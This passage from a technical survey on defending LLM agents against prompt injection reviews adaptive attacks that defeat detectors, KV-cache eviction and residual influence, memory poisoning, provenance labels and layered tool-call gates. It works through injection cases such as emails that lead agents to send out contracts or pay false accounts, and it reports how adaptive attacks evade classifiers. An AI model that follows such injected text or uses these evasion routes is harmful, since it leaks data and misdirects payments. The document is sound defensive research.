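Bhagwatkar and colleagues mainly conclude that the standard attacks are too weak. If one prompt to a language model can stop all of them, a more elaborate defence that does the same hasn't been shown to be any better.

### Attackers who adapt

To test this, they attacked agents on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in stages, moving to a stronger attack whenever the weaker one failed. In the last stage, the attacker knew the defence and revised the text after each failure. The cumulative success rate rose from 0% with the standard attacks to 30.0% by the last stage against the Sanitizer, and from 8.0% to 75.5% against PromptArmor.

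*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several defences. With one small model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence was 21.7% with fixed attack texts and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The first figure comes from 420 cases and the second from 40 that were known to be vulnerable, so the choice of cases may account for some of the difference.

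One of Munirathinam's detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but caught none once the attacker took its scoring into account. A second detector went from catching every attack to catching none, but his full set of detectors still caught all 20 texts that had evaded the second one. The attacker had targeted only that detector, so this shows that the detectors have different weaknesses, but not that the full set would withstand an attack aimed at all of them.

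By contrast, *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack on its own detector only slightly increased the share of missed attacks. An independent test would be stronger evidence.

How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Ji and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have little computing power and know little about their target, so ready-made attack texts are the most realistic threat. That is plausible for an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of companies. But many detectors are free to download, so an attacker can study the one the victim uses, and a large invoice would justify the effort. Ji and colleagues themselves designed an attack that exploits the mistakes that checking models make, and it raised the success rate against some defences nearly fivefold.

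### What classifiers offer that labels don't

A classifier needs no labels, no policy and no change to the agent or its model. A company can put one in front of an agent whose model it uses through an online service, even if nobody has decided what each tool may do.

Memory use and running time depend on the type. Liu and colleagues, who built RedVisor, say that using a second large model as a detector roughly doubles the memory needed, and that rewriting every text causes long delays. A small classifier avoids most of this. Even the Sanitizer was faster than CaMeL in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, taking 3,348 seconds on a set of attacked tasks, compared with CaMeL's 8,417.

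Classifiers can also catch attacks that need no tool call. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, for example, one attack was an instruction to leave a deadline out of a summary. A classifier could flag that instruction before the agent reads it.

It is less certain that a detector would notice an attempt to distort a summary. Liu found that every detector and judge missed whole classes of attack that differed from its training data, including instructions to perform a task unrelated to the user's. All the attacks in AgentDojo aim to make the agent take an action, so a high score there doesn't measure how well a detector catches distorted summaries.

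## Cache eviction: removing the injected text from the model's working state

A classifier may flag Marta's email only after the model has read it. By then, the software that runs the model has stored the results of processing it, and deleting the email from the transcript may leave those results in place. Cache eviction deletes them too, but it removes the email's influence completely only if the software also recomputes everything after the email.

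### What the cache stores

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token i, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. This gives a set of weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the layer combines the values vⱼ in those proportions:

Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i.

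This step is called attention. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the software keeps them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of recomputing them. The cache holds a key and a value for every token in every layer. *Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) reports 31,104 bytes per token for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 27 layers and a compressed cache. At that size, a 10,000-token conversation would take up about 311 megabytes.

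Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so from the second layer on, a token's key and value depend on the earlier tokens as well as the token itself. For example, the cache entries for "Kind regards" at the end of Marta's email depend on everything above it.

### Eviction to save memory

Cache eviction is mostly used to save memory during long conversations, not for security. The software discards the entries that the model seems least likely to need. A method called H2O, for example, keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention.

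These methods ignore who wrote a token and what it is for, so they can discard a protective instruction. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested this with system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Each prompt contained a task and an order not to reveal it. The researchers applied five eviction methods to the prompts, then asked two models for their instructions.

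As the researchers evicted more of the cache, the models mostly kept doing the task but increasingly revealed the prompt. At the highest levels of eviction, leaks became less common again because too little of the prompt remained for the models to repeat. When the instruction not to reveal the prompt came before the task, several methods discarded much more of that instruction. When the task came first, task performance fell quickly instead. The researchers reduced leaks by protecting chosen words from eviction and by making the methods evict a similar share of each instruction.

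Chen and colleagues didn't test prompt injection, but a rule against following instructions in emails could disappear from the cache in the same way. Cache eviction can't remove a label or permission stored outside the model.

### Why deletion leaves an influence behind

In eviction for security, a person or a detector chooses the text to remove. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, divide the conversation x into three parts:

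x = p ⊕ e ⊕ s.

Here p is the prefix, e is the span to erase, s is the suffix, and ⊕ joins texts. In case A, p is the user's request and the start of Marta's email, e is the instruction to forward the contracts, and s is the rest of the email and everything after it. The conversation without the injection is x̃ = p ⊕ s.

KV(x) denotes the cache of x. The entries for p are the same in KV(x) and KV(x̃) because the model computed them before it reached the injection, but the entries for s differ because the model computed them with the injection in its context.

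As a toy example, suppose each part is a single token with one number, which measures how strongly the token inclines the model to forward the contracts. The numbers start at 0 for p, 1 for e and 0 for s. The first layer replaces each number with the plain average of that number and all the earlier ones, and the second layer stores the results in its cache. The next token takes the average of whatever the cache contains.

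| | p | e | s | Average for the next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection still in the cache | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Entry for e deleted | 0 | | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Entry for e deleted and s recomputed | 0 | | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the entry for e reduces the influence from 0.28 to 0.17. The remaining 0.17 comes from s, which initially contained nothing about the contracts.

In real models, this indirect influence can account for nearly all of a text's effect on a decision. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule that they may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and then changed the status to "shipped". The models still decided as if the order were pending when Li updated only the cache entries for the status, but they decided correctly when Li also recomputed everything after it. The status's own entries accounted for less than 1% of the decision.

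The models had already computed the answer while reading and stored it in the cache entries for later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Copying the entries for the eight most influential of these tokens from one run into another carried over 74% to 79% of the change in the decision, compared with at most 3.5% for eight tokens chosen at random.

The effect isn't universal. After the simple update, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step before answering rechecked the status and decided correctly. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) also found that a source can still influence the model through later cache entries after it has been removed, although the ordinary attack they tested didn't persist by default.

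### Recomputation, deletion and repair

The exact solution is to keep the entries for p and run the model over s again, which produces KV(x̃). Each token in s has to be compared with every token before it, so in each layer this takes

|s| × |p| + |s| × (|s| + 1) / 2

comparisons, where |s| is the number of tokens in s. With 1,000 tokens before a 100-token injection and 10,000 after it, that is about 60 million.

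KVEraser avoids most of this work. It leaves the entries for s alone and replaces those for e with artificial ones, which are meant to cancel the influence that remains in s. A small add-on to the model generates them. Li and colleagues train it so that, for any request u and likely answer a,

Pr(a | repaired cache, u) ≈ Pr(a | KV(x̃), u).

The number of comparisons now depends on the length of e instead of s. In the example above, it falls to about 105,000.

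They tested the methods on 100 cases in which a malicious skill file told the model to choose the wrong tool. Each method received the exact location of the file's text. These are the results with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Correct tool | Attacker's tool | Another wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the file's entries | 28 | 53 | 19 |
| Recompute the 15% of the suffix just after the file | 42 | 44 | 14 |
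| Recompute the last 15% of the suffix | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Keep the cache and tell the model to ignore the file | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| KVEraser | 86 | 14 | 0 |

Simply deleting the attacker's text did worse than asking the model to ignore the file. After deletion, the model still chose the attacker's tool in more than half the cases. Recomputing the whole suffix gave more correct choices than KVEraser but took 10.7 times as long.

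Deletion can also damage the cache. In another test, two sentences gave different numbers for the same keyword, and each method had to erase the earlier sentence so that the model would answer with the later number. Llama 3.1 8B always answered correctly after full recomputation or KVEraser, but did so in at most 3% of cases after simple deletion. Li and colleagues found that the wrong answers after simple deletion often included the correct number along with unrelated ones, which points to a damaged cache more than to a memory of the erased number.

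Simple deletion did better on questions about long documents, where the erased text was a misleading passage. Llama answered 63% to 79% of these questions correctly after deletion, depending on the dataset, and 90% to 94% with KVEraser. It answered all of them correctly after full recomputation, but the researchers had selected questions it could answer without the misleading passage.

KVEraser's main advantage is speed in long conversations. As the text grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, KVEraser's running time rose by 29.6%, while that of full recomputation increased 17.6-fold. This makes KVEraser attractive for removing an outdated document. But 14 failures in 100 is a high rate for removing an attack, especially as every failure gave the attacker the tool he wanted and the skill files weren't written to defeat KVEraser. An agent that can make payments or send files should recompute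 the suffix, even if the user has to wait.

### Leyline's two modes

Agent developers often edit a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as dropping old tool outputs that distract the model. Leyline gives them a standard command for this:

D = (start, end, R, m).

The first two values mark the span to remove, R is a short replacement text, and m selects one of two modes.

The default mode, AMORTIZE, splices the replacement into the cache and reuses the entries for the suffix. If the replacement is shorter than the original, the later tokens move forward, so their stored positions are wrong. The models that Leyline supports record a token's position by rotating part of its key through an angle that depends on the position. Leyline corrects this with one more rotation:

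new key = R(Δ) × old key, where Δ = length of replacement − length of removed span.

Here R(Δ) is the rotation for a shift of Δ positions. Applying it corrects the positions, but the remaining cache entries still contain information from the removed text.

Ma and colleagues demonstrate this with a prompt that contains the calculation 25 + 9 = 34 and later asks for the answer. They replaced the 57 tokens around the calculation with an 11-token note saying that the text had been truncated, so Δ was −46. The model answered 0 when it processed the edited prompt from scratch, but 34 when it used the spliced cache, although the calculation was no longer in the prompt.

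They present this as intended, since reusing the suffix saves time. On prompts of about 17,000 tokens, splicing reduced the typical response time by up to 241 milliseconds. But if a developer used the default mode to remove a hostile email, the email could still influence the model.

The other mode, FORGET, recomputes everything after the edit. Ma and colleagues include it for removing sensitive content or correcting a false tool result, and it is also the right mode for removing an injection. Their experiments cover only splicing, because recomputation is already a standard operation.

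### A deleted branch that still chose the recipient

An application can also delete text from its transcript and leave the cache untouched. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, study agents that try a line of action, called a branch, and then abandon it. In their experiment, the agent must send a sensitive file to an approved finance desk. During a branch that the application later rejects, the agent reads text naming a different recipient. The application deletes the branch from the transcript but keeps using the same cache to save time.

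The researchers wanted to be sure that any effect came from the cache and not from text that the model could still read. They therefore gave the model exactly the same final tokens each time and changed only what came before:

- With a stale cache, the rejected branch was still in the cache but not in the transcript.
- With a fresh cache, the software had rebuilt the cache from the remaining transcript.
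- In a cold restart, the model processed the remaining transcript from the beginning.
- In a comparison run, the rejected text was still in the transcript.

The experiment covered 63 combinations of seven models, three ways of delivering the injected text and three levels of forcefulness. With a stale cache, the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of them. These were the same 25 as when the text was still in the transcript, so deleting it from the transcript had prevented none of the attacks. With a fresh cache or a cold restart, the agent never sent the file.

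Even text that stated a recipient but gave no command redirected the file in 7 of 21 combinations. Two models sent the file to the attacker in all nine of their combinations, and three never did. When the researchers replaced the attacker's words in the cache with the same number of neutral ones, all 25 failures disappeared, which rules out the length of the cache as the cause.

The problem also appeared with the rollback feature of LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. LangGraph correctly restored its own transcript but doesn't manage the model's cache. In tests on five models, an instruction to distrust rejected content reduced failures from 25 of 45 to 14 of 45.

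Three repairs worked in every case tested. The software can rebuild the cache from the remaining transcript, cut it back to where the branch began, or restore a copy saved before the branch. The last two are exact and take little compute because a rejected branch comes at the end of the conversation, with no later text to keep. An injection in the middle of Marta's email is harder to remove because the user probably wants to keep the work that came after it.

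The flaw affects only software that deliberately keeps one session's cache across the deletion. Many servers reuse a cache only if its text matches the start of the new request, so they don't bring back deleted text. A developer who sends such a server the edited transcript gets the exact recomputation automatically. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave.

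### Checking that the text has gone

An agent that stops following the injection doesn't necessarily have a clean cache. The three models that never sent the file to the attacker also had the rejected branch in their caches, and a change in the next request might have been enough to make them act on it.

A better test compares the edited cache with one from a model that never received the text. The fak project ran a test of this kind. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, applies the idea to a version of Google's Gemma 3 model whose memory records which entries belong to which exchange. Ramesh measures the difference as

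KL(p_rebuilt ‖ p_edited),

the average of log(p_rebuilt / p_edited) over the tokens that the rebuilt model might produce next. It is zero if both give every token the same probability.

Removing an exchange's own entries from the cache made the model reveal fewer deleted facts than telling it to forget them. But a test for traces could still distinguish some edited caches from caches that had never held the deleted record. Ramesh also confirmed that the software had deleted the entries correctly, so the traces came from the entries that remained.

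Recomputation passes the stricter test. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) reports on a 48-billion-parameter model with a different kind of memory, which it updates as it reads. In all 80 contexts tested, replaying the conversation from a saved checkpoint and leaving out the deleted record gave the same internal memory and next-token scores as never storing the record.

### CachePrune keeps the text and changes how the model treats it

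In *CachePrune*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edit the cache without deleting any text. They look for the individual numbers in the keys and values that make the model treat a passage as an instruction, and set them to zero throughout the untrusted text. The model should still be able to use the facts in Marta's email, but be less likely to follow instructions in it.

To find these numbers, they take eight prompts that contain injections. For each prompt, they compare the probability that the model starts to answer the injection with the probability that it starts to answer the user:

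L = Pr(start of answer to injection) − Pr(start of answer to user).

The method then scores each number h in the cache by h × ∂L/∂h, which estimates how much h contributes to L. It takes each position's highest score across the tokens in the text and leaves out positions that are also important for answering the user. By default, it sets at most 0.5% of the positions to zero.

Unlike eviction, CachePrune doesn't require finding the injection. The software only needs the start and end positions of the outside text, which it has when a tool returns an email. CachePrune also applies its change before the model processes the text that follows, so the processing of that later text never depends on the unedited version.

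Wang and colleagues report that this greatly reduced successful attacks on three small models, which still followed the user's instructions. The tests involved answering questions about a passage, not using tools. The method also can't help in case B, where the false account number is data the model is supposed to use. And it could make the model less likely to follow a to-do list when the user asks it to.

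### How early the removal must come

Eviction can prevent a harmful call only if it happens before the model decides on that call. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured when the model makes this decision. They replayed AgentDojo tasks up to the point where the agent first reads an injection, then let the agent continue several times from each point.

Let p(s) be the share of continuations from point s in which the agent follows the injection, and ȳ the average over all points. They calculate

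V = Var[p(s)] / [ȳ(1 − ȳ)].

If the agent always follows the injection from half of the points and never from the other half, V is 1, because the outcome is settled once the agent has read the text. If it follows the injection half the time from every point, V is 0, because the outcome depends entirely on what happens afterwards.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. On banking tasks with reasoning, 66% of the variation in outcomes was settled when the model read the injection. This rose to 78% after 30% of the reasoning, 84% after half and 87% after 70%. The timing varies between models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, V was only 0.43 on banking tasks without reasoning.

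Some agents act on injected text almost as soon as they read it, which leaves little time to remove it. Of the runs in which Qwen3-8B followed the injection without reasoning first, 29% on banking tasks and 66% on Slack tasks included a harmful call in the same step in which the model read the text. Software that evicts flagged text only between steps would act too late to prevent these calls.

The injection stayed in the conversation in all of these runs, so V measures how predictable the outcome is if nobody intervenes. Removing the text after the model has read it may still help, even when V is high. Jia and colleagues suggest that a defence could intervene early in the reasoning, but they haven't tested one.

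Their results also suggest that the software should delete the agent's reasoning along with the email. In one banking run, the injection told the agent to change the account password. The first half of the agent's reasoning was about finding last month's bill and didn't mention a password. Yet the agent changed the password in that run and in all four continuations from the same halfway point. Deleting only the sentences that mention the injection would have missed this reasoning. CausalArmor avoids this by deleting all the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged text.

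The best time to remove an injection is before the model reads the email, because the software can then leave the text out of the input and has no cache to repair. Eviction is useful mainly when the warning comes later, for example from a slow detector or a replay check.

### What eviction leaves to the labels

Eviction also depends on a correct warning. If a detector misses the instruction in case A, nothing triggers the removal. In case B, the only hostile text is the account number. If the software deletes it, the agent has no account to pay, so neither the attacker nor Marta gets paid.

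Clearing the cache can't bring back contracts the agent has already sent, and it can make the incident harder to investigate if the software keeps no other copy of the email. The company should save the original email in a record outside the model before evicting its text from the cache.

Copies and conclusions are harder to find. In one of Ramesh's examples, a user says they now own four bikes, and the assistant repeats the number in its reply. When the user asks the assistant to forget this, the software has to remove the reply as well as the user's message. An agent that has read Marta's email may have written the false account number into a summary, a notes file or a message to a colleague. Even exact recomputation won't remove it from there, because the summary is part of s and the model will read it again.

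The untrusted label therefore has to stay on everything the agent derived from the email, even after the email is deleted. If the agent wrote a summary after reading the email, the conversation cannot become trusted again until the software also deletes that summary and recomputes the cache from the user's request alone. If the software cleared the label when it deleted the email, the agent could take the attacker's account number from its own summary and use it as trusted data.

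## What each layer catches, and what gets past all of them

Deleting Marta's email from the cache leaves copies elsewhere, which only labels track. Other layers can likewise catch attacks that another layer misses. A company gains less from combining layers if they miss the same attacks.

### Eight failures and six layers

In the table below, "labels" means the integrity and confidentiality rules without any endorsement. "Evidence" means a rule that a privileged action runs only if a trusted source supports the action and its exact arguments. The "records" column applies only if someone later reads the logs. Apart from the fault named in the row, every layer works as designed.

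"Stops" means the layer prevents the harm however the attacker words the text. "May stop" means the result depends on the wording, on chance, or on what the company has on file. A dagger (†) marks the 15 cells where researchers have tested that kind of attack against that kind of layer. The other 33 are based on reasoning about how the layer works.

| Failure | Classifier | Eviction | Labels | Evidence | Replay | Records |
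|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the email tells the agent to send out the contracts | may stop † | may stop † | stops † | stops † | may stop † | detects afterwards † |
| Case B: the email contains a false account number | misses | misses | stops | stops | misses † | detects afterwards |
| An injected instruction stored in memory and used next week | may stop † | may stop | stops † | stops | may stop † | detects afterwards † |
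| A forged approval | may stop | may stop | stops | stops | may stop | detects afterwards |
| A misleading summary with no tool call | may stop | may stop | misses † | misses † | misses | detects afterwards |
| A false amount in a genuine-looking invoice | misses | misses | may stop | may stop | misses | detects afterwards |
| A wrongly labelled source | may stop | may stop | misses | may stop | misses | detects afterwards |
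| A false tool description | misses | misses | misses | may stop † | misses | detects afterwards † |

Eviction mostly follows the classifier because it needs a warning, although a replay check can also supply one.

Labels stop case B only by stopping the honest payment as well. Replay checks miss it, as the tests of AgentSentry showed.

A false amount is harder to catch than a false account number because the supplier register contains no amounts. Labels help only if the policy restricts the amount as well as the account. Evidence helps only if the firm has a purchase order or an agreed price to check the amount against, and without one, an execution record doesn't help much either.

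An email might forge an approval by claiming that the finance department approved the payment on Monday. The claim is untrusted text, so it can't satisfy the integrity rule, and a gate that accepts only signed approvals ignores it. A replay check such as AttriGuard is less reliable here. It weakens the reasons an email gives for an action, but the date and the department's name could survive the rewriting as plain facts.

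Suppose instead that the user asks which invoices are overdue, and an injected line makes the agent leave out Marta's. The agent makes no privileged call, so labels, evidence and replays have nothing to check, and only the classifier and eviction can prevent the omission. Louck (2026) reports in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* that biased answers remained common under every defence in the study, including Louck's own. The software could warn the user that the answer draws on untrusted text, but the same warning would appear on almost every answer about email.

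A wrong label also defeats replay checks. If the software presents a stranger's message as the user's, AttriGuard keeps the message in the replay as part of the request, so the harmful call still appears and passes the check. MELON hides the message along with the request, so the call disappears from the replay and raises no alarm. Independent evidence can still help. For example, checking a false account number against the register would expose it, whoever seemed to have sent it. But if the gate accepts the user's request as evidence, it also accepts the stranger's message.

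The last row covers a tool description that misstates what the tool does. The description needn't contain anything that looks like an instruction, so a classifier has nothing to detect. Replays don't expose it either, because each one uses the same false description.

### An instruction that waits a week

An agent that reads Marta's email on Monday may save a note that her account has changed. The following week, in a new conversation, the user asks it to pay her, and the agent finds the note. If the memory software saved the text without its source, the note now looks like the agent's own knowledge.

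Louck describes three ways in which stored text can lose its origin. The agent may rewrite it in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or an attacker may plant several items that agree with one another. Louck's system therefore ties an item's authority to its origin:

1. When the agent saves an item, the software records the channel it came through. An item from outside can't support an action. The agent's own notes may inform an answer, and items from the user or a trusted tool may also support an action.
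2. Anything derived from an outside item keeps the outside item's status. This includes the agent's summaries and the output of a trusted tool that received outside text as input.
3. Before a privileged action, the software finds the value that matters, such as the account number, and checks whether an outside item led to it. If so, the action runs only if two independent trusted sources support the value, or if the user approves that exact action.

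The register counts as one source, so paying the account in the note would require a second, such as a confirmation from the bank. This is stricter than the register check described earlier, but it stops an attacker who controls one trusted source from approving a payment alone.

Louck compared the system with other kinds of defence on eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded after the text lost its origin |
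|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content of each memory | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what each memory came from | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that cover one conversation | 84% | 68% |
| Authority tied to origin | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row is Louck's stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES, and it treats everything in memory as clean. Its figures therefore apply to those systems only if developers don't save labels along with memories.

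Every defence in the table still let the agent carry out legitimate actions that two trusted sources supported. Louck also ran the system with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of 96 runs without the defence and in none with it.

A stricter content judge wouldn't have stopped every attack without also blocking legitimate actions, because the malicious notes read like ordinary ones. Louck tried a range of thresholds for a language model that scored each memory for malice. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. At the first threshold that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of attacks succeeded.

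Louck checked the design's rules with software that explores every state a small model of the system can reach. The guarantee assumes that the software identifies each channel correctly.

### Labels find the calls that need evidence

Louck also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the recorded origins, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, up to 44% of the time. Without the rule that lets trusted sources support an outside value, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rate nor the share of tasks completed.

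This is good evidence for giving labels and witness checks different jobs. A broad rule based on labels blocks attacks along with much ordinary work, and witness checks then use evidence to allow the ordinary work.

Labels also reduce how much evidence a company needs. In a made-up example, an office agent proposes 1,000 calls in a week. Of these, 300 are privileged, and 120 of those have an untrusted value in an argument that matters.

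- With labels alone, the software blocks all 120.
- With evidence alone, it has to look for support for all 300, because it can't tell which ones an outsider may have influenced.
- With both, it looks for support for 120. If the firm's records support 90 of them, a person has to decide the other 30.

Evidence can't replace the confidentiality labels. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Marta a receipt, and an injected line makes it attach the contracts. The request and the supplier register both support Marta as the recipient. Only the label on the contracts, which lets only the user and the firm's lawyer read them, shows that she shouldn't receive them. A gate could require separate evidence for each attachment, but it would then need a list of who may read each file, which the label already provides.

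### An order of checks for one call

The checks can run in an order that never lets a language model approve a call. Before the agent reads anything, the software labels each input by its channel, and a classifier may remove text that it flags. When the model proposes a call, ordinary code then does the following:

1. **Freeze the call.** The software puts the tool name and arguments into a standard form and computes a digest. If it can't parse the call, it returns an error to the model.
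2. **Check the tool.** It compares the tool's description with a signed copy. If they differ, it disables the tool and alerts staff.
3. **Check who will receive the data.** If a recipient isn't a permitted reader, it blocks the call. Only someone entitled to share the data can override this.
4. **Check the labels on the choice of tool and on every argument that directs the action.** If they're all trusted, it skips the next step.
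5. **Look for evidence.** If a trusted source supports an untrusted value, the software releases that value for that argument only. If a source contradicts it, the software blocks the call and alerts staff. If there's no evidence either way, it asks the user, on a card made from the frozen call.
6. **Look for signs of injection.** For actions that are hard to undo, the software can also run a replay check or a classifier. An alarm sends the call to a person, but a clean result can't overturn an earlier refusal.
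7. **Write the record.** If the recorder doesn't confirm the entry, the call doesn't run.
8. **Run the frozen call once.** The software uses up the permission first. If the connection drops, it asks the bank what happened before anyone tries again.

Calls that only read data inside the company can skip steps 4 to 6, although their output still needs a label.

Suppose the firm has a purchase order for Marta's invoice. The legitimate payment fails the label check in step 4, but the register and the order support its arguments in step 5, so it runs. Step 5 stops Case B because its account number doesn't match the register. Step 3 stops Case A, which would also fail step 5 because the user never asked the agent to send the contracts.

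The slower and less certain checks run late, so they run on fewer calls. Louck measured 1.3 microseconds for a check on stored origins and about two seconds for a model to judge the content.

When the software refuses a call, it can name the argument that failed, but it shouldn't reveal the account number in the register.

The software also has to limit how often the agent can ask for approval. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated an agent under an attacker's full control that kept sending requests to a reviewer. With no other gate, the reviewer eventually let through a severe action in every run. A limit of two requests per task reduced this to 37.4% of runs, and a limit of one to 17.3%. The reviewer was a formula that made a mistake more likely with each extra request, so the percentages don't describe real people. But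 even a careful reviewer who makes occasional mistakes will eventually approve a harmful action if the agent can ask without limit.

### Misses can coincide, and false blocks add up

Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 5%. An attack gets past both with probability

Pr(both miss) = Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the two layers fail independently, this is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. If every attack that the second layer misses also gets past the first, it is 5%, and the first layer has added nothing. For miss rates a and b, the possible range is

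max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ Pr(both miss) ≤ min(a, b).

Out of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 100 and the second misses 50:

| How the misses overlap | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 |
| Independent | 5 |
| The second layer misses 30% of what the first missed | 30 |
| Complete overlap | 50 |

To find its place in this table, a company has to test the second layer on the attacks that got past the first, because two separate benchmark scores don't show how much the layers' misses overlap. The overlap also depends on the attacker, who can look for text that defeats both layers at once. Two classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to share weaknesses. A classifier and a supplier register have less in common, but both miss a false amount when the company has no record of the price.

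In one case simulated by Aljumaily and colleagues, requiring human approval for severe actions added work for the reviewer but prevented no further attacks, because the gate already blocked every severe action the attacker tried.

False blocks, by contrast, accumulate across layers, because a call has to pass every one. If two layers wrongly block 2% and 3% of legitimate calls, together they block between 3% and 5%, depending on the overlap. If the errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%. A task with ten such calls then has a 1 − 0.9506¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one false block, compared with 18% for the first layer alone.

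Attackers can also try more than once. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38.2% with ten and 99.2% with a hundred, so some targets were evidently harder than others. Repeating the same attack doesn't help against a rule that gives the same answer every time, although an attacker can use different attempts to search for a gap in it.

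### Three tests of defences around the model

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks, with a separate scorer that checked what each agent did. They tested each defence on 156 attacked runs and 78 ordinary ones per model. Their strictest gate, the "task-bound" one in the table, allows only the actions and arguments that the task requires and restricts where confidential data may go.

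| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning, source markers and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Careful checks on arguments | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-bound gate | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
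| Task-bound gate, warning, source markers and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

The task-bound gate let through 2 attacks with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one. All 14 were on the same task, in which the injected text made the agent put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. With the larger model, every attack on that task succeeded. This experiment is the closest to the example of the false amount on an invoice, because the action is legitimate and only its content is wrong.

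Adding the warning, markers and detector stopped all 14, so here the layers did make up for each other's gaps. With these additions, the smaller model completed 44% of ordinary tasks, down from 71%, while the larger model completed as many as before. In the simulations, when the attacker controlled the model completely, attacks succeeded in 23.1% of runs with or without the additions, though none were severe.

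The attacks on the real models were fixed texts, and the gate's permissions matched the scorer's list of authorised actions. The gate's near-perfect results on the other 12 tasks are therefore partly due to how the test was set up. Aljumaily and colleagues tested taint tracking and human approval only in simulation, where sending actions to a reviewer whenever the agent had read untrusted text cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%.

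In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) used a more realistic setting. They ran OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's own files and accounts, on a real machine with test email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small sum. Their 169 attacks arrived through seven channels, and some included a forged trail of approvals. Without their defence, 10.7% to 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

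The defence has two layers. The first is a detector that looks for known attack patterns before the model reads the text. The second applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. The decision depends on the tool, its arguments, the detector's findings and whether the conversation is tainted. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%.

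To get that zero, Zhao and colleagues counted every call sent to a person as stopped, which assumes the person would refuse. They also wrote seven of the rules for the resources in their own benchmark. They didn't test the layers separately, so the result doesn't show whether the filter stopped anything the rules would have missed.

In 123 ordinary tasks with 899 tool calls, the defence sent 8 calls to a person and blocked 1. This interruption rate is low, but many of the tools in those tasks fell outside the seven rules. A company with more sensitive tools would probably see more interruptions.

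Narisetty and colleagues tested one defence, Progent, against an attacker who knew how it worked. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes from the user's request. The model can widen the rules as tool results arrive, so untrusted text can influence them. The attack therefore presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

The researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model three times on part of AgentDojo. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%, and the researchers suggest that its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. No attack succeeded on office tasks, even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the three averages rise to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

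Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks with Progent, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that is developing agent security tools, and they tried only one handwritten adaptive attack. Their result is limited evidence that rules outside the model are harder to defeat than classifiers. We can infer little from it about attackers who search for attacks automatically or use only permitted actions.

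### Failures that several layers share

All the checks may depend on the same piece of information or software, so a fault there can defeat several layers at once.

**Source labels.** In LivePI, attacks through group chats succeeded in all 15 cases with all five models. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model in the same role as the owner's requests, but marked emails and web pages as tool output. A label checker that relied on those roles would have trusted the strangers, and so would an evidence check that accepted the user's words as authorisation. The defended agent still stopped these attacks, which suggests that it helps to base some rules on what a call does, not only on who seems to have requested it.

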